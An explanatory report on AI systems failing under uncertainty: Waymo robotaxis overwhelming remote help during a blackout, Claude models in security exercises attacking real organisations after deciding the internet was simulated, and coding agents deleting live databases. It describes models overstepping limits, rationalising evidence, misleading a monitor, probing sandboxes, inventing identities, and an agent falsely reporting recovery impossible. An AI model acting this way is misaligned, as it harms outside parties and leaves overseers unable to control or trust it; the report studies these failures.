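Suppose a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars each meet 10 dark traffic signals an hour and send a help request at 5% of them, for a total of 400 requests an hour. Ten remote workers who take 90 seconds per reply can each answer 40 requests an hour, or 400 in total, so they just keep up. If the cars send requests at 10% of the signals, the total rises to 800 an hour and the backlog grows by 400 an hour.

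The backlog grows more slowly as more cars stop, because a waiting car meets no more signals. If the outage continues, the queue levels off at about 400 cars, or half the fleet. The 400 still moving send 400 requests an hour, which is all the staff can answer, so each car that asks waits about an hour for a reply. Raising the share of signals at which a car asks by 5 percentage points causes all of this. Even a 5% share would cause delays in practice, since requests arrive unevenly and staff with no spare time cannot catch up after a busy spell.

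On an ordinary day, the cars become uncertain at different times and for unrelated reasons. If each of the 800 cars requests help once every ten hours, the staff get about 80 requests an hour and spend a fifth of their time answering them. The number rarely differs much from 80, because when one car has a problem, most of the others usually don't. A blackout makes every car uncertain at the same time for the same reason. Similarly, insurers can cover a city's house fires with modest reserves because few houses burn on the same day, but an earthquake can damage most of the houses at once.

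No single car can detect this problem, because each dark signal looks much like one in a small outage, where asking worked. In the earlier example of deleting a folder, the penalty for asking was fixed, but here it rises with the number of other cars in the queue. A threshold for asking that Waymo set when it had few cars could therefore become wrong as the fleet grew, even if the cars still judged intersections just as well.

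The company could hire more people, but a staff large enough for the worst day would have little to do on most other days. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 people are on hand at any given time to help Waymo's cars worldwide. Replies may also take longer in a blackout, when a worker has to judge a crowded intersection. In the invented example, doubling the time per reply would halve the number of replies the staff could give.

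In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that a company's poor systems for ranking and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff would explain. He also noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others. A worker who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to proceed while it is still blocked by another car further down the queue.

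Sources disagree on whether the backlog was the main cause. CBS News reported that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, and Smith had raised a similar possibility before Waymo published its account. Waymo's explanation seems more likely for most of the stoppages, because the cars' requests could not have overloaded the people answering them without reaching them. Patchy coverage may also have held up some of the cars.

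### When stopping blocks the road

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and request help when they are uncertain how to proceed. Stopping protects the passengers and anyone in front of the car, but a car stopped in the middle of an intersection can also delay an ambulance several streets away.

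Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition should include a minimum standard. He writes that a car that merely pauses in a moving lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of the usual automation scale rather than level 4. Level 3 requires a person to be ready to take over, while level 4 requires the car to be able to reach safety by itself. On this view, Waymo's cars needed a better fallback, such as pulling over, as well as faster replies.

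Koopman called the events an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He argued that Waymo had too many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as its cars ran into difficulty. At 4 pm, nearly three hours into the outage, the company was still telling journalists that its cars were serving the city. Waymo's representatives testified that the electricity company had been too optimistic about when power would return, and that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Those are understandable reasons to wait, but with each additional hour, more cars could join the queue for help.

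Koopman's distinction between management and software is a little too sharp, because the software determined how often the cars sent requests to staff. Waymo has since changed that software. The same staff might have coped with fewer requests.

Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew the opposite lesson and told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer. He blames a rule requiring a mobile connection, and thinks the cars could have pulled over without one. The 7,000 successful crossings give his view some support, although Waymo has not said how many of them involved human help. Waymo also told the hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers do. That is the company's own figure, and it excludes any harm caused by a stationary car delaying a fire engine.

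### One answer for the whole fleet

Waymo's main remedy was to tell the cars about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". At the March hearing, Jain said that the company could notify the whole fleet of an outage and that, once notified, cars did not need to contact the remote team at dark signals. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders.

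The approach makes sense because hundreds of cars were sending nearly the same request. If one message cut the share of signals at which cars send requests from 10% to 1%, the ten workers in the invented example would receive 80 requests an hour instead of 800. But a message about the power cut does not help a car determine whether the police officer in front of it is waving it through. If staff sometimes prevented mistakes, some of those mistakes will now happen, and the number depends on how often a reply changed what the car was about to do.

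Outside experts have asked for safeguards that do not rely on the company's own judgement. In a Reuters article, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, proposed requiring operators to get additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. A paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley, cited by Smart Cities Dive, recommends that regulators make companies take part in simulated emergencies. Such drills could show whether a company's help desk would be overloaded in a real disaster.

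### Hearings and later stoppages in 2026

Regulators initially struggled to find out how large the failure had been. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a California Public Utilities Commission conference in January, Waymo's representative Jack Stoddard acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders. He refused to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, as SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports. The count of 1,593 stoppages became public through data Waymo gave the commission.

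At the March hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the hotline wait of about 50 minutes with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* describes how, the day before the hearing, a Waymo car froze in a street in Austin, Texas, and forced an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting to take another route.

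The next mass stoppage in San Francisco came after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Heavy traffic trapped dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. There was no power cut this time, so information about dark signals could not have helped, but the cars had again met the same difficulty together.

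Two weeks later the mayor asked California for standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 News, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*). By the end of the month there was also a proposal for federal standards to keep driverless taxis from blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). The mayor's office now believes that the cars do well in normal conditions and fail in unusual ones, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company magazine. The summary puts Waymo's fleet at more than 4,000 cars, up from about 2,500 at the time of the blackout, so a shared problem can now affect many more of them.

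In November, California's motor vehicle department ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The next day, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo suspended service across much of the Bay Area, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Its cars had already caused some traffic jams in the floods. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reports that the following week, Waymo stopped all service in the city before more storms arrived.

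Pausing the whole fleet in advance is abstention on a larger scale. It prevents both the queue and the blocked streets, but it leaves people without the service in bad weather. It also requires warning, which forecasts can give for storms, but an earthquake or a substation fire would happen with cars already on the road, many of them carrying passengers.

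## Claude models that took the internet for a simulation

Language models often have to work out whether their surroundings are real, because developers test them in simulations. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that some of them had broken into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet.

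The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither knew that the environments were online. The models saw only the text their tools returned and had to infer what produced it, a case of partial observability.

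### Four incidents in seven runs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the three that the search found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth that the first search missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

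| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that its targets were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine | Treated the machine as part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Called the internet simulated and continued |
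| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an outside organisation's system | Concluded that the internet was a replica, but stopped on recognising a real company |

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic had not told the models which systems they were allowed to access. It had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that its released products have, as is standard in such tests.

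The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task with the command meant for that, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it got into a stranger's machine. Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the others and has studied it in less depth.

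Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It spent most of the run trying to open an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It then uploaded its package there. Anthropic thinks that the 15 systems that installed it all belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

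### Two accounts from the same company

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to" an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", what Anthropic had told them. Security exercises often include realistic details, so such details were not clear evidence that a target was real. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three models it then knew about, was the only one to stop. It warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

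By September Anthropic had changed its mind about much of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude said about them. It now identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything, and still thought proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

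The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring after Anthropic restarted the run from that point and let the model take up to ten more actions, because it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. The chance of stopping during a longer run depends on whether the decisions are independent. If every block of ten actions carried a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, 43% of runs would stop within 100 actions and 94% within 500. If a run that continues once tends never to stop, extra time would barely raise the chance of stopping. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

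Both accounts are partly right, but about different parts of the runs. A person told there was no internet would also have taken the first outside website for part of the exercise, so ignorance explains how the runs started. It explains much less about how they continued, since the models then had hours to notice that something was wrong. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within the first 70 of its 1,881 actions and published the package about 1,300 actions later. Soon after choosing the plan, it wrote that on the real internet such an attack would be "NOT okay".

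### Clues that all pointed one way

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. Anthropic showed each output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probably real. In the original run, the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it wrote before each action, clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It attributed the output to a simulation in 72% of cases and did not discuss whether the output was real in the other 27%.

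Differences in setup explain part of this gap. The fresh copies had not read that there was no internet access, and they were answering a direct question, whereas the original model commented only when the subject came up. But even among the outputs it commented on, the original model called fewer than 2% real.

Under Bayes' rule, a strong initial belief can outweigh a few clues, but not many. Suppose the instructions justify odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and the clues are independent and each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Each clue then doubles the odds of reality, so seven of them bring the odds to 128 to 99 in favour of reality. Anthropic's July argument amounts to saying that such clues are almost as likely in a good simulation, so they should hardly move the odds. That is a fair point about a realistic-looking website, but it is less convincing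 for the obstacles that Mythos 5 met when it tried to register accounts, or for the outside systems that began installing its package.

In any case, the July argument would only justify ignoring the clues, and Mythos 5 often counted them as evidence for a simulation. It described the variety of real websites it found as a sign of a "very elaborate" simulated internet, and took the security scanners for scripted actors. A rational belief cannot work like this across the board, because

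P(simulated) = P(clue) × P(simulated | clue) + P(no clue) × P(simulated | no clue)

The model's current belief is an average of what it would believe after seeing the clue and after not seeing it. If seeing scanners makes a simulation more likely, seeing none must make it less likely. A model that would have concluded "simulation" either way learns nothing from the scanners.

Some of Mythos 5's arguments were also wrong. Anthropic reports that the model did not recognise the genuine authorities that certified its connections and inferred that they were fake. It also treated the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment. A model's training text ends some time before people use the model, so a correct date can appear to be in the future.

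The research model investigated more carefully and made a milder version of the same mistake. It spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) testing whether the internet was real. The evidence was mixed. Some replies came back implausibly fast, and a well-known public storage site was missing. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the observations to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model classed only 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. When asked afterwards whether it had been biased, it always conceded that it had, at least in part.

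### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

To find out what would have stopped Mythos 5, Anthropic chose two points in the transcript, one where the model was still exploring and another, at action 67, where it was about to commit to the malicious package. The researchers edited the output before each point to make the environment look more clearly real or more clearly simulated, then sampled five turns from the model.

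At action 67, signs that the environment was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45% in every condition. At the earlier point, this rate varied between 74% and 89%, and the edits had no significant effect on it. In one replay, the model noted that this looked like the real package index or "a very complete simulation", and continued anyway.

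The 88% is the share of replays in which the model mentioned that the target might be real, not the probability it assigned to that. A model that thinks the chance is small may mention it and still go ahead. But a small chance matters when the possible harm is large, as in the earlier example of deleting a folder. At a 5% chance that the target is real, going ahead is better than stopping only if the harm is less than 19 times the benefit. Here the benefit was one more solved exercise and the harm was an attack on strangers' computers, so even a 5% chance should have been ample reason to stop.

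In one replay, the researchers interrupted Mythos 5 at action 81 and asked how likely it was that the target was real. It said 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding, it replied that the 5% had been a lazy hedge and that 1–2% or less was closer. More generally, when the model admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases, adjusting its stated belief to fit its plan, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

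When the researchers added a line to a tool's output explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. But a model that stops only when someone removes all doubt will rarely stop in practice, because anyone who knew enough to write that line would have disconnected the internet instead.

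### How a chosen course shapes later beliefs

Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model said yes most often near the beginning, in as many as 88% of answers shortly after it committed to its plan. The share was still around 60% at action 170, but fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package.

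Over the same period the model was collecting more evidence that the internet was real, which should have made it less confident that it was in a simulation. Psychologists know of a similar pattern in people, who find reasons why a course of action was right after committing to it. A language model has a further reason to behave this way because it continues a text, and by then the text contained hundreds of steps that assumed a simulation.

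An accidental feature of the run fits this explanation. The software compacted the transcript twice to make room for more. After the second compaction, the share of answers acknowledging real-world impact jumped from near zero to about 40% before settling at around 30%, possibly because compaction had removed much of the reasoning that supported the old conclusion. But the share fell after the first compaction, so the effect depends on more than the length of the transcript.

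The researchers tested the influence of recent activity more directly by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

After three turns of the model's own work, the reminder had lost more than half of its effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The experiment does not show that the model's own actions caused the loss, because an instruction further back in the text may have less influence whatever comes after it. A fair comparison would put unrelated text in the gap. The cause hardly matters to someone writing instructions, because a rule stated once at the start of a 30-hour run will be thousands of turns back when the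 model needs it.

### Whether the model believed what it wrote

It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 was mistaken or, in some sense, pretending. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when told that its reply was a private note the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. It was also slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%), though this difference is too small to be strong evidence.

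Anthropic also used a tool that translates the network's internal activity into short written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions at which the model called its surroundings simulated, the description indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up content. Some descriptions also stated that the model was building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument for continuing at that moment, so the descriptions may only have summarized the text.

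It is unclear whether Mythos 5 sincerely thought it was in a simulation, but it failed either way. If it did think so, it was badly calibrated and had stopped learning from evidence. If it had doubts that it did not write down, it acted when it should have stopped. The experiments suggest some of both failures, which the opening of this report described. The clues barely affected the model's conclusion, and when an edit made it voice doubt, the doubt barely affected its actions.

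### Doubts about permission, and a way out

When asked during the attack, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time it said it was authorised to access the system. It had reasoned that the site must belong to the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission, the model admitted every time that nobody had. It had the information it needed all along, but it raised the question of ownership or authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

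Evidence that the situation was real made little difference to Opus 4.7. It acted against the company 67% of the time with a registration record for a long-established business inserted, and 69% of the time without it. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Coding agents in ordinary work also have to judge whether they have permission, usually without such a notice.

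The research model was much safer when it had a way to stop. In the original run, its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, which made the task impossible. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then always stopped within four turns of finding its target gone. Without that option, unmistakable evidence that the internet was real led the model to leave the real systems alone, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated. A long enough search is likely to end in another mistake.

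### Simulated repeats and a misled monitor

The experiments on Mythos 5 all branch off from one run. To measure how often such behaviour occurs, Anthropic built new exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, on an internet that really was simulated. It counted severely harmful actions, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 150 runs. It also gave the models coding tasks that they could not complete without trying to break out of their sandbox (the closed environment they worked in). It scored the models separately for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

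| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Average bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | About 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | About 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | About 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | About 1.6 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models tested, acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5, but still did so in about a third of the runs. In every such run, they had first stated that the environment was fake. They concluded this less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to cause harm afterwards.

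The bias scores do not explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than the rest. Opus 4.7's reasoning was slightly more biased on average, but it did severe harm about a quarter as often. Recklessness, or greater skill at finding things to attack, must account for some of the difference. Mythos 5 was not the worst on every measure, since the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox in 70% of runs.

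Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates. An automated auditor set up the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such impossible tasks occur in ordinary use. Any such test is also flawed because a model that says the environment is simulated is right, and its conclusion may even have been well founded if clumsy details revealed the simulation.

Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever is checking it. Anthropic uses a language model to read transcripts afterwards and flag dangerous behaviour. On the Mythos 5 run, this monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the run as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning from every transcript would not be a good solution. The monitor detected the research model's attack only because that model had written about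 the harm it was causing. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and these caught the behaviour reliably.

### What the training may have taught

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but did find some likely contributors. Much of a model's training takes place in simulations, where the conclusion "this is simulated" is correct. In some faulty computer-use tasks that could not be solved as intended, Mythos 5 guessed passwords or paid with a colleague's card and wrote that this was acceptable in a sandbox. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of its training and became rarer as training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged them.

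This training setup resembles CoinRun's, where the coin was always at the end of the level in training. If every system a model attacks in training is a mock-up, the training cannot teach it to behave differently towards real ones. A model that assumes it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure will be right throughout training, but it will be wrong if it is unsure about a real system.

Anthropic had prepared training tasks that might have helped. Each was impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. It released the second version, which employees found much more usable and which had only slightly worse alignment scores. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks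 a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on a wider set of them had an average bias score of 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

That decision would have been hard to fault given the evidence at the time. Some of that evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. A model that gives up too early or asks too many questions is a nuisance every day, while the harm from one that never gives up may not show until something goes badly wrong.

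### Limits of the evidence

Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses in its methods. Models do not write down everything that influences them, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Edited transcripts cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment, and a replay that starts halfway through still contains the earlier bad behaviour. Language models did most of the grading, and the researchers could not check every judgement. They trust comparisons between conditions, such as 90% against 40% for the reminder, more than any single rate. They also say they disagree among themselves about what it means for a model to believe something.

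A more basic limit is that Anthropic was investigating its own products. It has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. On 23 November 2026 METR's list of updates included no report on these incidents, but one may still exist, since the list also omits METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. On 5 November METR published a study of Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the study is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

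### A test with the internet deliberately open

Some outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers an AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured network cannot explain these actions.

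In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. The attempt failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in AISI's investigation the model continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

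This weakens the most reassuring result from September, when one unambiguous sentence stopped the original plan every time. Together, the two experiments make it hard to argue that Mythos 5 would have behaved well if it had known the facts, though they do not strictly contradict each other because they used different transcripts and messages.

### When a model suspects a test

AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why. The two explanations are better training and evaluation awareness, in which the model detects that it is being tested and behaves accordingly. In March, METR (2026) called for deeper investigation of evaluation awareness in a review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August,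 lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse or better as a result. Mythos 5 went ahead on the grounds that nothing around it was real, so nobody could get hurt. Another model with the same suspicion might behave well because it thinks someone is watching. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

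Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes Anthropic's *Siren* evaluation, published on 24 November, in which researchers gave six models routine maintenance tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left useful files or credentials outside. Mythos 5 misused this material in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, although Mythos 5.1 had never tried to leave its sandbox in the September test. The four newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, but they also mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67%, compared with 29% and 36% for the older two. The researchers do not know whether the newer models were more cautious because they suspected a test or because of their training.

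The published figures put an upper limit on how often a model misuses material when it doesn't voice suspicion. The least favourable combination is a model that misuses material in 1.6% of scenarios and voices suspicion in 67%. Even if all the misuse occurred in the other 33%, the rate there would be 1.6 / 0.33, or about 5%, still far below Mythos 5's 25.8%. This assumes that a model which suspects a test says so. The calculation also applies only to these scenarios, and Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out that the rates are not estimates of how often such misuse occurs in everyday use.

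*Siren* also tested simple remedies. When the researchers described the sandbox and gave the models six rules, including one to stop and report if a task required access they did not have, the models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. Clubic reports that with these instructions the newest models left it in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, while Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. In a separate trial, giving the models a tool for reporting a security flaw to the people in charge lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points.

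## Coding agents that guess what they are allowed to do

A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands for its user. The user usually describes the goal in a few sentences and leaves the agent to work out the rest, including which files, databases and passwords it may use. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to stop making changes. In April 2026, an agent from another company deleted live data while working on a test system. Both agents were doing ordinary work for a customer, unlike the Claude models in the security exercises.

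### A deletion during a freeze

The Replit user was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He was trying "vibe coding", which means building an app by describing it to an agent instead of programming it. On 18 July, his ninth day of trying it, he found that the agent had deleted records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze and clearly told the agent not to change anything. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but some of these may have been about invented data. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin's remark about the warnings follows a description of another fault, a database of 4,000 fictional people.

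Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and live customers. Lemkin himself did not know this, and SaaStr admits that it had never occurred to its team. An agent experimenting on the test version was therefore also experimenting on the live data. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development" had deleted production data (the data a live service runs on), and he called the deletion unacceptable.

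It is less clear what the agent had assumed. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent later admitted "panicking" when its database queries returned nothing. Perhaps it thought the database was empty or broken and tried to rebuild it. But its explanation is weak evidence, because it came in reply to an accusation. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it describes what led to the command. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude's statements of belief after the security exercises.

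### A false report about recovery

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide stated that a rollback also reverses database changes.

TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". If so, the agent didn't know the answer and guessed, much as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. SaaStr instead describes the false claim as lying and concealment. Ignorance seems more likely to explain this claim, but it does not easily explain the fake reports and misreported test results Lemkin had complained about earlier, since the agent should have had access to the real results.

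The false report could have made a recoverable loss permanent. Lemkin told Nolan that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The second deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder describes the deletion in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). On 24 April 2026 the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match.

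It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required an access token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the volume, which contained the live database, with a single command that took nine seconds. The volume's backups also disappeared from view, leaving Crane with a three-month-old copy. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

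Railway later recovered all the data, according to one of its staff (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. Crane treats this as a confession, but it deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's account. The circumstances support this account better than the Replit agent's, because the task was in staging and the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which does not show what the volume is for.

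PocketOS is also a clearer case of an agent guessing about permission. Nobody there had told the agent to leave that volume alone, because nobody expected the agent to go near it. Lemkin's agent, by contrast, broke an explicit ban, so missing information can explain at most why the damage reached live data.

### What instructions leave out

The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the rule did not literally apply. Most programmers would see that the rule's purpose covered the deletion, and the agent concluded the same when Crane questioned it afterwards.

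The agent also had a rule against guessing, but an agent that treats "this volume belongs to staging" as a fact has no reason to apply it. This is the failure to represent uncertainty described at the start of the report.

People leave a lot out of their instructions because they expect the reader to know it. Crane did not write that a token in an unrelated file was off limits, or that fixing a login problem mattered less than his customers' bookings. The agent fills such gaps with whatever is likely. Abdelwahab similarly writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and that it often misunderstands the difference between staging and production.

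An agent's likely guesses about what it is allowed to do are mostly right, which makes the danger hard to notice. Suppose an agent makes 200 assumptions a week, each with a 99% chance of being right. On average two are wrong, but most mistakes lead to an error message or a failed test, and the agent can correct them. If four of the 200 come just before an irreversible step and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of those four is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. Over a year, the chance of at least one such error is about 88%. A user could still work with this agent for months without seeing such an error and reasonably conclude that it was safe.

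### Experiments on incomplete instructions

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests how coding agents handle missing information. It uses an underspecified version of the programming test SWE-bench Verified and separately examines how well agents notice that something is missing, ask a targeted question, and use the answer. Both proprietary and open models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones.

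An agent has to notice a gap in its instructions, ask about it and use the answer, so weakness at any step limits the benefit of the others. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks when the instructions are complete and 30% when they are not. It notices half of the gaps, asks a useful question about 80% of those, and correctly uses 75% of the answers. It then recovers 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 30%, of the lost performance, raising its success rate from 30% to 39%. Using every answer correctly would raise the rate only to 42%, while noticing every gap would raise it to 48%.

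An agent that cannot recognise incomplete instructions will also ask questions when nothing is missing. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks lack something essential, and the agent asks a question in 80% of those and 40% of the complete ones. It asks 48 questions, 32 of them unnecessary. Telling it to ask more often would catch more of the real gaps but also add unnecessary questions.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) examines which questions are worth asking and which ones a user can answer. It studies a single round of clarification, measures how much different types of information contribute to success on software tasks, and uses the results to design training rewards. The related methods it lists include one by Suri and colleagues, which uses uncertainty estimates to decide when to ask, and one by Sun and colleagues, which trains agents to limit the burden on the user as well as to complete the task.

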